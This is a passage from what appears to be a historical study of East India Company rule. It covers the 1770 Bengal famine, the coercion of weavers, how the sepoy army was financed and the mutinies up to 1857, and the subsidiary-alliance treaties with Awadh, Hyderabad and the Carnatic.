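Datta's estimate fits the uneven pattern of the famine better than a loss of one third everywhere. It is still uncertain because the records are poor, and some districts may well have lost a third of their people. Even the lowest estimate means more than a million people died in a province whose taxpayers the Company needed.

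### Drought and policy

Drought started the famine. Depopulation was worst in northern Bengal and Bihar and slight in the wetter south-east. The Company demanded revenue in all these areas, so taxation alone cannot explain the pattern.

Hunter doubts that any government could have done much. Bengal had few means of moving food, and he quotes a proverb that compares late relief to watering the top of a tree after cutting its roots. He also blames the council's ban on hoarding. By his account, the ban made merchants afraid to store grain, so rice stayed cheap in the first months and people ate too much too soon. The price then rose from three farthings a pound to twopence, and to fourpence in some places. Hunter had worked in Bengal during the famine of 1866 and admired the government's encouragement of private trade then, which may have coloured his view. A higher price in 1769 would have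 saved grain, but it would also have left the poorest hungry earlier.

The argument about transport is only partly convincing. By early April 1770 the Company had brought nearly 34,000 maunds of rice from Bakarganj, in the south-east. The supervisor of Purnea wrote later that year that Calcutta had been well supplied while the places that fed it were almost destitute. Boats could clearly move a good deal of grain to the people the Company chose to feed.

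The Company could also have provided relief without boats by taxing people less. Temporary tax cuts were common after bad harvests, and local officials kept proposing them. The council promised to let Burdwan defer up to three lakh rupees in tax until the next year, and eventually collected all of the deferred tax.

High revenue demands also made it harder for landholders (zamindars) to help the hungry, because those who still owed their full revenue had less to give. *Subsistence Crises in Late Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Bihar* summarises Paul Greenough's argument that Bengalis expected a king or zamindar to feed them in a shortage. In the council's defence, it did not know which landholders would pass a tax cut on to their cultivators, and under the dual government it distrusted the Indian officials who might have told it.

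The Company's tax demands, its grain purchases and its servants' private trade made the famine worse, though the Company did not cause the drought. The surviving figures are not enough to tell how many deaths each of these three practices caused.

### The weavers lose their other buyers

The Company treated weavers badly in years of good harvests too. Before it gained power in Bengal, it had to compete with the Dutch, the French and Asian merchants for cloth. A weaver usually took an advance from a merchant, bought yarn, and delivered the cloth at an agreed price. The advance tied him to that merchant, but demand was growing faster than supply, so he could bargain for good terms. He could also secretly sell the cloth to someone else.

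Prakash describes how, within months of Plassey, the Company's men were seizing cloth that weavers had made for the Dutch. By 1769 the Company had divided its buying in Bengal among nineteen districts, each under a British commercial resident. At Khirpai, in western Bengal, the resident had his staff count the weavers and looms, then assigned weavers to the Company's middlemen. These weavers could not work for anyone else until they had delivered what they owed the Company.

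Prakash's account of the Khirpai district in 1767 comes from Dutch records, and the Dutch had reason to complain about a rival that was shutting them out. For one kind of cloth, the English paid 10 rupees apiece and the Dutch paid 12.44. English inspectors graded as third quality cloth that the Dutch would have bought as first. The resident, John Bathoe, bought silk yarn at 16 tolas (a small unit of weight) to the rupee and sold it to weavers at 7 to 9.

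Bathoe profited even from cloth that the Company refused. That year he rejected 896 pieces and returned them to the middlemen, taking 3 rupees on each for himself and half a rupee for his chief Indian agent. The middlemen sold many of them for 6½ to 7 rupees more than the Company's valuation. The weavers sent a delegation to Calcutta to ask for a price they could live on and won an order in their favour. Bathoe ignored the order and threatened to arrest them if they persisted.

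Middlemen still secretly supplied some cloth to the Dutch. On the south-eastern coast, where the Company had less power, weavers could also leave. In 1774 weavers around Ingeram stopped work and moved to Dutch and French settlements after the resident used soldiers and beatings to enforce his contracts. The Madras council reprimanded him and brought back the independent merchants. In 1778 about a thousand weavers stopped work at Cuddalore, and many went to French Pondicherry. The nawab of Arcot ordered his officials to seize those who had left, but the Company also agreed to pay more.

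Weavers who stayed could make poorer cloth. The dispute at Cuddalore began when the resident blamed falling quality on worn loom combs and the weavers blamed a shortage of yarn. The dispute shows that holding weavers to a contract was not enough to get the Company good cloth, though it does not show that the weavers were deliberately adulterating the cloth.

The Company wanted cloth from Gujarat, the south-eastern coast and Bengal. Prakash finds that it used more force where it had more political power, with the least in Gujarat and the most in Bengal. The Company's need for weavers did not restrain it once it could keep other buyers away.

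Trade kept growing under coercion. The Company's exports from Asia rose from 8.3 million Dutch guilders a year in 1758–60 to 23.1 million in 1777–79, with Bengal still the largest supplier. But the weaver's share of the cloth's price seems to have collapsed. Dutch figures for one kind of muslin suggest that weavers were paid about a third of the price for their labour in the 1680s. In 1794 the Company's resident at Dhaka put the share at 6.25 per cent. The two figures may cover different cloths, so the comparison is rough. Prakash, in *From Negotiation to Coercion*, separates the injustice to weavers from the effect on output, and doubts that the Company ruined Bengal's textile industry.

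### What the Company's dependence protected

The Company needed enough cultivators to pay its taxes and enough weavers to make the cloth it exported, but it had little reason to save any particular person as long as others could pay or work in that person's place. Under *najay*, surviving villagers automatically owed the taxes of those who had died. On Datta's estimate, the famine killed about one person in twenty, a loss that survivors with savings could cover for a year or two. If Hunter's estimate is right, about a third of the population died, and tax receipts still recovered by 1771–72.

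How soon the Company would notice a loss also mattered. It would have noticed the loss of a soldier or a fort labourer within days, and it arranged rice for both. A cultivator who died in May 1770 might already have paid that year's tax, so the Company might not notice the loss until the land lay empty the next season.

The people collecting the money had even less reason to look ahead. Hastings wrote that many tax contractors held leases of only one year and had "no Interest or Check" to stop them from taking more than the land could bear. Governors did not stay long either; Verelst left as the famine began, and Hastings replaced Cartier in 1772. Verelst and Cartier may have cared about the future, but neither had to govern the emptied districts for long. Local officials gained credit for collecting the full revenue in a bad year. Hunter thinks this encouraged them to exaggerate shortages,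 which helps explain why the council discounted their warnings.

The loss of so many people hurt the Company. Cloth production at Malda fell by more than half in 1770. The next year the council struggled to find labourers for its fort, and much of the land had too few people to farm it. In 1772 commissioners found some of the best land in the province abandoned. Borah links the famine to the financial crisis of that year, and *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine* argues that it permanently changed the Company's administration.

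Some of the reforms of 1772 were meant to rebuild the population. Hastings and his colleagues abolished a tax on marriage because they thought it discouraged population growth. They also ended many petty fines, ordered tax contractors to give each cultivator a written statement of what he owed, and set the contractors' leases at five years. These changes came two years after the worst of the famine, when receipts had already recovered. Hastings told the directors that the famine's effect on revenue had been "even unfelt, but by those from whom it is collected".

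Cultivators who survived the famine gained some bargaining power. By 1776, Hunter writes, Bengal had more land than people to farm it, and landholders had to compete for tenants. A cultivator could leave one estate for another with a lower rent. Weavers were scarcer too, since spinners and weavers made up between a third and a half of the dead in Malda and Purnea. But they could not bargain as cultivators did, because the Company still restricted who could buy their cloth.

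## An army of Indian soldiers paid from Indian taxes

During the famine the Company bought rice for its soldiers first, because it could not hold Bengal without them. The army was made up mostly of Indian sepoys, with few Europeans, and Indian taxes paid for all of it. In 1765 Clive argued that the Company could secure what it had won only by bringing its three European regiments up to 1,000 men each.

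### Hiring from an existing market

North India had a market for soldiers long before the Company needed one. Kolff's *Naukar, Rajput, and sepoy* (1990) traces the sepoy back to at least the fifteenth century. Men from Awadh, Bihar and the country around Banaras travelled long distances to fight for rulers who would pay them, and they changed employers when they got a better offer. Other Indians called them *purbias*, or easterners.

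The Company hired its first Indian soldiers in small numbers. Weapons and Warfare dates the earliest, a company of Rajputs at Madras with their own officers and weapons, to 1664. According to Herring, a historian of the 1857 rebellion, the Company did not give such men European arms and drill until its wars with the French in the mid-eighteenth century. Major Stringer Lawrence raised the first sepoy companies at Madras in 1748. Clive raised the first Bengal battalion, known as the Red Regiment for its coats, in January 1757. The Company drilled the recruits to load, fire and move together on command, and replaced their matchlocks with flintlock muskets.

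After Plassey the Company looked for recruits in Bengal, but it wanted men about five feet seven inches tall and could not find enough. Its officials also believed that men from wheat-growing areas made better soldiers than men from rice-growing areas, so they recruited farther west. *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) reports that 263 of 279 men who deserted from one regiment in 1824 came from Awadh.

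Awadh remained a separate kingdom until 1856. The Company was therefore taxing cultivators in Bengal to pay soldiers who mostly came from elsewhere and so rarely guarded money taken from their own villages.

The Company left much of the recruiting to the sepoys. A man going home on leave brought back relatives and neighbours and vouched for them. This cost little and discouraged desertion, because a deserter would shame the man who had sponsored him. It also filled regiments with men from the same villages and castes. In a battalion raised at Banaras in 1814–15, nearly four fifths of the men were Brahmins, the priestly caste, or Rajputs, a caste of soldiers and landholders. The Company encouraged this by turning away men of low caste, and it adapted army life to the religious rules of those it accepted.

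Some families had other reasons to send a son. Sitaram Pandy, a Brahmin from Awadh, enlisted because his uncle, already an officer, urged him to. His father was fighting a lawsuit over a mango grove and agreed because a son in the army could help. A soldier could send a petition through his commanding officer to the British representative at the court of Awadh, and the local judges usually took notice of these petitions. Some historians doubt that Sitaram wrote the memoir that tells this story, but David thinks it is genuine.

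### Pay and pensions

At the start of the nineteenth century, a sepoy earned seven rupees a month, while a field labourer earned between two and six. The Company also paid regularly, which few Indian rulers did, and a Bengal sepoy might send three quarters of his wages home. According to the National Army Museum, land grants and social standing also attracted recruits.

The pension gave sepoys a reason to stay in the army. Under rules introduced in 1837, a sepoy whom surgeons found unfit after fifteen years' service received four rupees a month for life. William Sleeman, a British official who had served with sepoys, thought the pension was probably the strongest tie between the government and its Indian soldiers. By the early 1840s the Bengal army had more than 22,000 pensioners, more than one for every four men still serving.

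But the seven rupees bought less each decade. The price of grain nearly doubled between 1796 and 1852 while the basic pay stayed the same, so sepoys became cheaper for the Company in real terms. Sepoys also had to buy their own food and parts of their uniform, and pay to transport their baggage on the march.

### British officers and Indian officers

The Company let only Europeans command its regiments. From 1809 it trained cadets at its own college at Addiscombe in Surrey. By the 1850s a regular Indian infantry regiment had places for 24 British officers, although many were usually away in better-paid jobs. *The Company's Sword* (2022) argues that these officers used their authority over Indian soldiers to claim political influence for themselves.

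The British officers could not have run a regiment alone. Each company had Indian officers and sergeants who passed on orders, kept discipline and knew the men's families. An Indian officer rose by seniority, which usually took decades, and could never command the regiment. The most senior infantry captain, or subedar, earned about 92 rupees a month. The Company depended on these men to make the army work, but offered them nothing beyond that rank and pay.

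The Company also kept some wholly European infantry and artillery in each of its three armies (Bengal, Madras and Bombay), and the British government lent it regiments of the regular British Army.

### How many soldiers the Company had

| Date | Force counted | Indian | European | Indians per European | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1746 | Watchmen hired on the Madras coast | 2,000 | – | – | Weapons and Warfare |
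| 1757 | Clive's army at Plassey | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | Clive's account |
| 1796 | All three armies | 57,000 | 13,000 | 4.4 | Standard reference totals |
| 1806 | All three armies | 130,000 | 24,500 | 5.3 | Standard reference totals |
| 1835 | All three armies | 112,684 | 18,016 | 6.3 | Governor-General Bentinck, in David |
| 1837 | All three armies | Under 200,000 | 37,000 | Under 5.4 | *Sahib*, a history of British soldiers in India |
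| Early 1857 | All three armies | 232,224 | 45,522 | 5.1 | Parliamentary return, in David |

The figures for 1835 and 1837 can hardly cover the same troops, since the number of Europeans did not double in two years. The ratio of Indian to European soldiers is more reliable than the totals. It ranged from 4.4 to 6.3 between 1796 and 1857, but was nearly eight in 1857 if military police and local forces are included.

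Lord William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828 to 1835, thought that was too many. He wanted one European for every four Indians, but the Company never reached that proportion. A European private cost the Company about ten rupees a month in basic pay, nearly 50 percent more than a sepoy, and the Company also had to bring him from Britain.

### How taxes paid for conquest

In 1691 the directors had wanted an army and government in India that could live on local revenue, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. Bengal's taxes made this possible. A simple calculation gives the size of army that a given revenue could support:

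*soldiers = (yearly revenue − fixed charges) ÷ yearly cost of one soldier*

In 1766–67 the Company had £2.5 million left after its fixed charges, or about 208 lakh rupees.

A soldier cost an estimated 200 rupees a year. His wage of seven rupees a month comes to 84 a year. Sir Charles Wood, the minister for India in the early 1860s, said that officers' pay and allowances made up nearly half the cost of a regular regiment, which brings the total to about 170. Rounding up to 200 allows for Indian officers and equipment. This estimate combines a wage from about 1800 with a share of costs from 1861, so the results below are only rough.

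| Money available | Pounds | Lakh rupees | Sepoys it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fixed charges, 1766–67 | 2,500,000 | 208 | 104,000 |
| After army and government costs too, 1766–67 | 1,250,000 | 104 | 52,000 |
| After army and government costs too, 1770–71 | 275,000 | 23 | 11,500 |

The first row is an upper limit, because the same money also had to pay for European troops, artillery and civil government. The second row shows how many more sepoys the Company could have hired if it had spent nothing on goods for export.

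The army in turn won the revenue. About 7,000 men fought for the Company at Buxar in 1764, and the grant of the diwani that followed left the Company with 208 lakh rupees a year. That was about 50% more than the whole cost of the army and civil government in May 1765, which was about 138 lakh a year. At 200 rupees each, the men at Buxar would have cost only 14 lakh a year, but that figure greatly understates the cost of the war because it leaves out every other garrison and the higher cost of European soldiers.

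Alavi (2008) notes in *The Company Army and Rural Society* that historians usually attribute the growth of the Company's power to its larger tax base. An Indian ruler with less revenue could copy the red coats and muskets but could not pay as many soldiers every month.

The advantage could shrink quickly. The surplus fell by more than three quarters in four years (third row of the table), mainly because of military spending. After 1793 the Permanent Settlement also stopped the Company from increasing Bengal's land tax, so it needed revenue from new territory, or loans, to pay for a larger army.

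New territory often failed to pay for itself. Soldiers had to stay to hold it. Farming in Sind and the Punjab, which the Company annexed in the 1840s, was also less prosperous than along the Ganges. The government of India spent more than it raised in 33 of the years between 1814 and 1859, and borrowed to cover the gap. Peers (1995), in *Between Mars and Mammon*, calls British India in the 1820s and 1830s a "garrison state".

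Much of the army guarded the tax money that paid for it. In 1849–50, more than 30,000 Bengal soldiers were protecting treasure. The army's chief administrative officer reported that a third of its Indian troops were on duty day and night throughout the year.

### Why sepoys rarely refused together

The Company tried to save money on new territory by cutting its soldiers' allowances. Sepoys received extra pay for serving outside British India. Once the Company annexed a province, service there no longer counted as foreign, so the men who had helped conquer it could lose the extra pay if they stayed.

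In 1844 four Bengal regiments objected to serving in Sind without an allowance that troops had received during its conquest. The Company disbanded one regiment, discharged 281 men from two others, and sentenced 38 men from the fourth to punishments ranging from prison to death. The governor-general then granted a new allowance to troops in Sind, which gave the sepoys part of what they wanted, although the leaders of the protest had been punished.

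The same quarrel followed the annexation of the Punjab in 1849. Sir Charles Napier, the commander-in-chief, heard that up to 24 regiments were disaffected. In February 1850 one of them, the 66th, tried to seize a fortress. Napier disbanded it and gave its number to a battalion of Gurkhas, hillmen from Nepal and the nearby mountains. He told the governor-general that he meant to show the army's Brahmins "that they cannot control our enlistment".

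Sepoys could therefore refuse to serve, and sometimes did, but usually only one or a few regiments at a time. A regiment that acted alone risked losing its places to outsiders. A man who lost his place also lost his pension, and his family lost the money he sent home.

Indian soldiers also had fewer other employers over time. In 1750 a soldier who disliked his pay could look for work with another Indian ruler, but the Company then defeated many of those rulers and disbanded their armies. The end of the Sikh kingdom in the Punjab alone put about 100,000 soldiers out of work, and the Company hired some of them. Soldiers became more dependent on the Company, even though it needed them as much as ever. Rand, in *Military labour markets in colonial India*, argues that the Company's ability to monopolise these markets secured colonial rule.

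The three armies also had little to do with one another. Madras recruited mostly in the south. Bombay recruited some men from the same areas as the Bengal army, but mixed them with others and paid less attention to caste. Madras and Bombay sepoys usually kept their families with them in the army's quarters, while most Bengal sepoys left theirs in their home villages.

Those village ties made the Bengal army's recruits reliable while they were content, but also gave discontented regiments a way to communicate with one another. Henry Lawrence, a British officer and administrator, warned in 1844 that the sepoys came from too small an area and had "too much of clanship among them".

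### The mutinies of 1764 and 1806

The Company faced its first serious mutiny in Bengal before it held the diwani. In 1764 its sepoys were angry that European soldiers had received far larger shares of a gift from the nawab, Mir Jafar. That September a battalion in Bihar locked up its British officers and said it would no longer serve. Hector Munro, the new commander, used other troops to capture the men. A court of Indian officers convicted the ringleaders, and Munro had more than twenty of them tied to cannon and blown apart. A month later he and his sepoys won the Battle of Buxar.

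Sepoys mutinied at Vellore, a fort in southern India, in July 1806, mainly over religion and dress. The Madras army had introduced a turban that looked to the sepoys like a European hat, and had forbidden them to wear caste marks or earrings on parade. Many feared that the Company meant to make them Christians. The mutineers raised the flag of Mysore, whose ruler, Tipu Sultan, the Company had defeated and killed in 1799. His sons were prisoners in the fort.

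The sepoys killed more than a hundred European soldiers. Cavalry from Arcot, about sixteen miles away, recaptured the fort the same day and killed several hundred sepoys. The directors recalled Bentinck, then governor of Madras and later governor-general, and the army withdrew the dress rules.

Both mutinies began in one place, and loyal troops close by ended them before other regiments joined.

### The rebellion of 1857

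By 1857 the Bengal army had many complaints. Its pay had lost value and its Indian officers had no prospects. An 1856 order required new recruits to serve overseas, which many high-caste Hindus believed would pollute them. The annexation of Awadh the same year ended the privileged petitions that had helped families like Sitaram's.

Then the army introduced a rifle whose greased cartridges soldiers had to bite open. Sepoys heard that the grease contained cow fat, which offended Hindus, and pig fat, which offended Muslims. A regiment at Berhampore refused the cartridges in February, and the Company disbanded it at the end of March.

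On 10 May three regiments mutinied at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, and marched to the city, where the last Mughal emperor lived on a Company pension. Delhi had no British regiment, and its three Indian infantry regiments joined the rebellion. The rebels declared the emperor their ruler. Mutinies followed along the Ganges and in central India. At Kanpur, where the only European unit was a company of artillery, four Indian regiments mutinied, three of infantry and one of cavalry.

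David estimates what happened to about 66,000 men of the Bengal army's regular infantry.

| What happened | Officers and men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutinied | 36,750 | 55% |
| Disarmed or disbanded by the British | 23,837 | 36% |
| Stayed loyal | 5,748 | 9% |

These figures leave out men on leave who later returned to duty. Some mutineers went home, while some men whom the British had disarmed joined the fighting. David estimates that about 50,000 trained soldiers, including cavalry and other forces, fought the British. Dispossessed landholders and princes joined them, as did many villagers, especially in Awadh.

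Historians disagree about why the army rose. Many think religion and caste were the main causes. Eric Stokes, who studied the rural revolt, thought sepoys feared losing the high-caste status that secured their hold on army jobs. Others see the sepoys as peasants in uniform who shared their villages' anger over land and taxes. David argues that pay, promotion and poor relations with British officers mattered more, and that conspirators used the cartridges as a pretext. After they mutinied, many regiments kept their ranks and drill, seized the local treasury and looked for a new ruler to serve. Indian officers often took over British officers' posts.

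This evidence shows that many mutineers wanted a better employer. It is weaker evidence that religion was a pretext, since a man could believe his faith was in danger and still want higher pay. Low pay alone also cannot explain the rebellion, because the British kept the infantry sepoy's basic pay at seven rupees until 1895, yet the rebuilt army had no mutiny before 1886.

### Why the rebellion failed

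The rebels could not pay their soldiers. The sepoys had kept their weapons, training and officers when they left the Company, but they no longer had its tax system to fund them. The emperor promised infantrymen ten rupees a month and cavalrymen thirty, but he had no treasury in May, and his officials could not collect the land tax during the war. By September his troops were demanding 573,000 rupees a month and threatening to plunder Delhi, but each infantryman received only one rupee on 2 September.

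The British also stopped many regiments from joining the rising. At Lahore on 13 May, three days after it began at Meerut, they used one British infantry regiment and artillery to disarm three Indian infantry regiments and one of cavalry. They disarmed more Indian regiments at Peshawar later in May and around Calcutta in June.

Other Indian soldiers helped the British defeat the mutiny. Several Gurkha battalions stayed loyal, as did more than 12,000 men of the Punjab Irregular Force. Many of the Punjab force were Sikhs, Pathans and Punjabi Muslims, who had few ties to the Bengal sepoys. In the Madras army only two regular regiments showed signs of mutiny. Bombay had only a few outbreaks, although about a quarter of its infantry were high-caste men from the same part of India as the Bengal sepoys. Caste alone is therefore a poor explanation, which supports David's view that how each army treated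 and disciplined its men mattered.

Britain sent the rest of the troops. India had about 43,000 European soldiers before the rebellion and 98,000 by 1859, and the number of British Army regiments there rose from 27 to 76. The British retook Delhi in September 1857 and Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, in March 1858. Troops from Bombay helped defeat the rebels in central India that year, and the last fighting ended in 1859.

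Without the loyal Indian troops, the British would have had far fewer soldiers in the summer of 1857, before most of the reinforcements arrived. But they needed only enough soldiers from other regions to stay loyal so that they could hold out until more Europeans came.

### A different army after 1858

The Crown took over the Company's army and territory in 1858. A royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the war minister, recommended keeping about 80,000 Europeans in India. It wanted no more than two Indian soldiers for each European in the Bengal cavalry and infantry, and no more than three in Madras and Bombay. The British also took nearly all the artillery away from Indian soldiers and stationed European troops at every major base.

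The army gave Indian officers more responsibility and promoted them by merit instead of seniority. It cut the number of British officers in a regiment from 24 to six or seven. It also replaced the tight coat and heavy hat with looser clothing and turbans.

The largest change was that the Bengal army shifted its recruitment from Awadh and its neighbours to the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. By 1893 only nine of its 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus. Wood wanted regiments to differ from one another, so that if one mutinied, the next would be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

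## Treaties that made other Indian states dependent

Outside Bengal, the Company signed treaties with other Indian rulers that historians call subsidiary alliances. It kept troops in their states, promised to defend them and charged them for the service, so these rulers paid for part of its army. The Company had once needed Indian rulers' permission to trade, but rulers who signed these treaties came to need its soldiers to stay in power.

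Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, signed the best-known of these treaties, though the Company had been working out the terms in Awadh since 1765. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *Empire of Influence* that the system set a precedent for British indirect rule across Asia and Africa.

### What a ruler agreed to

The treaties with Awadh show the terms most fully. Hansard's record of a House of Commons debate, *HC Deb 28 May 1806 vol 7 cc366-94*, quotes them at length because the MP James Paull was accusing Wellesley of breaking them.

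Under the treaty of February 1798, the Company took over the whole defence of Awadh, against rebels as well as foreign enemies. It agreed to keep at least 10,000 men there, and the ruler would pay the difference if it "should become necessary" to keep more than 13,000. The terms Paull quoted did not specify who would decide whether more were necessary, and the Company commanded the troops.

In return, the ruler paid a subsidy in monthly instalments. Awadh owed 76 lakh rupees a year under this treaty, or about 6.3 lakh a month. Soldiers expected regular pay, so the Company wanted the money on time even when the harvest was late or the ruler's tax collectors had not paid him.

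The ruler also accepted a Resident, a British agent who lived at his court. *Empire of Influence*, a review of Wilkinson's book in Asian Review of Books, describes Residents, most of them army officers, as brokers between Indian rulers and the Company's senior officials. They also gathered intelligence, and depended on Indian secretaries who knew the court's customs. Wilkinson finds that some Residents misrepresented their activities to protect their authority, and that officials in Calcutta often did not reply to them. Awadh's ruler paid for the Resident's office and, from 1781, also paid 25,000 rupees a month for a regiment to guard it.

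The fourth term barred a ruler from making his own alliances or employing officers from rival European nations. This also stopped him from looking for a cheaper protector.

Finally, the Company wanted security for its money. In 1798 Awadh's ruler promised that if he fell behind on his payments, he would give whatever security the Company thought satisfactory, and in 1801 the Company demanded land.

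The same treaty promised him "full authority over his household affairs, hereditary dominions, his troops, and his subjects", but he could hardly exercise that authority if he had to disband his troops to pay for the Company's.

### Awadh from 1765 to 1801

After his defeat at Buxar, Shuja ud-Daula, the ruler of Awadh, agreed to pay for the Company's troops only when an attack on his country made them necessary. In 1773 he and Hastings fixed a price for a brigade of two European battalions, six sepoy battalions and a company of artillery, and the Company promised never to ask for more.

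When Shuja died in 1775, his son, Asaf ud-Daula, had to accept a price nearly a quarter higher and give up Banaras, which Clive had returned to Awadh ten years earlier. This time the Company swore to ask for nothing new during Asaf's life. By 1781 he was also paying for a temporary brigade, three cavalry regiments and a number of British officers. He told Hastings that he could not afford them, and Hastings agreed to remove them from the bill.

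| Year | Ruler of Awadh | What he owed the Company for troops |
|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Shuja ud-Daula | The extra cost of troops sent to help him |
| 1773 | Shuja ud-Daula | 2.1 lakh rupees a month while a brigade served him (25.2 lakh for a full year) |
| 1775 | Asaf ud-Daula | 2.6 lakh a month (31.2 lakh) |
| 1781 | Asaf ud-Daula | 2.85 lakh a month (34.2 lakh) |
| 1787 | Asaf ud-Daula | 50 lakh a year, including the Resident's costs and some pensions |
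| 1797 | Asaf ud-Daula | Up to 55.5 lakh a year |
| 1798 | Saadat Ali Khan | 76 lakh a year |
| 1801 | Saadat Ali Khan | No subsidy, but land yielding 135 lakh a year |

The treaties understate what Awadh paid before 1787. According to the historian James Mill, quoted in Book Excerptise, Lord Cornwallis admitted that the Company had unjustifiably taken 34 lakh rupees a year from Awadh for nine years. Cornwallis set the payment at 50 lakh and ordered the Resident to stay out of Awadh's internal affairs, a settlement that lasted ten years.

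Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, estimates that payments to the Company took 74 per cent of Awadh's revenue between 1784 and 1792. That seems too high as a share of all the tax paid in Awadh. In 1801 half of Awadh yielded 135 lakh rupees a year, so the whole may have yielded about 270 lakh. A yearly payment of 50 lakh to the Company would be less than a fifth of that. Roy's revenue figure probably covers only the money that reached the ruler's treasury after tax contractors and landholders had taken their shares, but the ruler had to pay the Company out of that treasury.

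Asaf died in 1797. Sir John Shore, the governor-general, first recognised Wazir Ali as his successor, then decided that he was not Asaf's son and replaced him with Asaf's brother, Saadat Ali Khan. The new ruler paid 12 lakh rupees for this help, handed over the fortress of Allahabad, and accepted the higher subsidy of 76 lakh. Shore expected him to struggle to pay the subsidy for at least the first year.

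Wellesley arrived three months later. He wanted Saadat Ali to disband most of Awadh's own army, which the Company's directors also thought large, useless and expensive. Saadat Ali objected that this would leave him "no authority whatever over his dominions or his subjects". In November 1799 he offered to abdicate in favour of his son. Wellesley proposed instead that the Company take the whole country and exclude the family from power for ever, and Saadat Ali withdrew his offer.

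Wellesley sent more troops and charged Saadat Ali for them. He then demanded that Saadat Ali either hand over the government or give up enough land to pay the army. By July 1801 the Company's officers were telling tax contractors in some districts not to pay Saadat Ali their usual advances. Saadat Ali complained to the Resident that the British had taken away his means of collecting revenue, and "you then call upon me to make payments".

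The Nawab of Awadh signed the treaty in November 1801, ceding land to the Company "in perpetual sovereignty" in place of the subsidy, according to the treaty's title in the British Library catalogue. The land's revenue was 78 per cent higher than the 1798 subsidy, although the Company now had to govern the land and pay for the extra troops. Awadh lost about half its territory, and Company land surrounded what remained on every side except the north.

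Paull was prosecuting Wellesley and credited him with no honest motive. He said that Saadat Ali had been late with only one instalment, but the directors reported arrears of 18 lakh rupees in 1799, equal to nearly three months' subsidy. Saadat Ali paid these arrears in full before the Company took half his country as security for future payments.

### Awadh from 1801 to 1856

Saadat Ali kept the rest of Awadh on condition that he governed it as the Company's officers advised. His successors no longer owed the subsidy, and the Company's troops protected them from invasion and revolt. This protection made it less urgent for them to control their officials or satisfy their subjects. Roy quotes a nineteenth-century British historian who claimed that Awadh's ruler could not have collected a rupee without the Company's sepoys.

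In 1837 the Company made another treaty, this time with Muhammad Ali Shah, who now had the title of king of Oudh. Qatar Digital Library's *Treaty between the East India Company and the King of Oudh* describes the papers sent to London. The treaty let the Company put its own officers in charge of badly governed districts. London cancelled it, but the governor-general told the king only that he would not have to pay for extra troops.

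Lord Dalhousie, a later governor-general, decided that Awadh's kings had broken their promise of 1801 to govern well. In February 1856 the Resident asked King Wajid Ali Shah to sign away his government. He refused, and the Company annexed Awadh anyway, backed by an army that had first entered the country to protect one of his ancestors. The kingdom covered about 29,000 square miles and had 6.5 million people and annual revenue of about £1.4 million.

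### Hyderabad and the Carnatic

The Nizam of Hyderabad signed a treaty with the Company because he had lost a war to the Marathas. They beat him at Kharda in 1795, and he agreed to pay them 310 lakh rupees. *Our Faithful Ally, the Nizam* (Fraser 1865) prints the terms. Sir John Shore, the Company's governor-general, had refused to defend him. The Nizam relied more heavily on troops under French officers and moved closer to his recent enemy, Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore.

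Wellesley offered the Nizam the protection that Shore had refused. Under the treaty of September 1798, the Nizam dismissed the French officers and accepted a permanent British force, according to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026). A second treaty in October 1800 raised the force to 10,000 men. To pay for it, the Nizam gave the Company the land he had received when the allies divided Mysore the year before. *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G. in India, 1798-1805*, a manuscript essay, adds that the Nizam let the Company settle his disputes with other states.

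Once the Nizam had paid for the force with land, he could no longer fall behind on a subsidy. But he also borrowed from the Company to pay for a separate contingent under British officers. In 1853 he assigned Berar and other districts to the Company to cover the contingent's pay. Fraser, whose father had been Resident at Hyderabad, writes that interest made up most of the debt. The Company was supposed to spend an eighth of the revenue from these districts on governing them, but it spent a quarter. After the Nizam stayed loyal during the 1857 rebellion, the British cancelled the debt and returned some of the land.

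In the Carnatic, the Company ended up ruling the family it had helped to put on the throne. Muhammad Ali, the Company's candidate in the wars of the early 1750s, had borrowed a great deal of money, much of it from Company employees. By 1780 he was bankrupt, and some of his troops joined the army of Mysore when it invaded.

After Tipu's death in 1799, Wellesley accused Muhammad Ali and his son of secretly writing to Tipu. The son, by then nawab, died in July 1801. Wellesley offered terms to the nawab's reputed son, who refused, and then to a nephew, who accepted. The new nawab kept his title and a fifth of the revenue, while the Company took the remaining revenue, the army, the courts and the civil government.

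### How Indian rulers understood the treaties

Paying for protection was already normal in India. The Marathas demanded *chauth*, a quarter of a territory's revenue, and in return were supposed to leave it alone. Roy describes eighteenth-century India as a market for protection, in which rich but weakly defended states paid one military power to keep others away. Awadh had feared the Marathas and the Afghans, so a contract with the Company looked like buying protection from a new supplier. Unlike earlier protectors, the Company kept its troops there permanently and could forbid Awadh to hire anyone else.

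A ruler could think of himself as sovereign at home without claiming complete independence. Awadh's rulers were the Mughal emperor's viziers and the Nizam was his viceroy, though neither took many orders from him. They could accept a stronger patron and still expect to command their own troops and subjects. Saadat Ali repeatedly raised those rights, and may have planned to appeal in person to the British king and Parliament.

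Mughal rulers who assigned a district's taxes to pay soldiers kept their title to the land and could in principle take the taxes back. Fraser explains the Nizam's grant of Berar in much the same way. The Nizam kept his sovereignty there and could reclaim the land by depositing enough cash to guarantee the contingent's pay. Saadat Ali's treaty of 1801 gave him no such right.

The rulers also swore to some of these agreements personally. In 1775 both sides took an oath "according to their respective faiths", and the promise to make no new demands lasted only for Asaf's lifetime. The Company could therefore ask for better terms whenever a ruler died, as it did in Awadh in 1775 and 1798 and in the Carnatic in 1801.

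British politicians disagreed about what the treaties meant. In the debate of 1806, Whitshed Keene argued that India had no law except force, so its princes did not have the rights of European kings. Philip Francis answered that the force was British. Charles James Fox, then foreign secretary, held that a government recognised a prince's sovereignty by making a treaty with him. He also argued that the British had more reason to keep their promises because they could easily break them.

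In 1819 the Company encouraged Awadh's ruler to call himself king instead of the emperor's vizier. The new title made him formally independent of the emperor, who had no power over him anyway, but the Company kept its army in his country.

### The coalition of 1780

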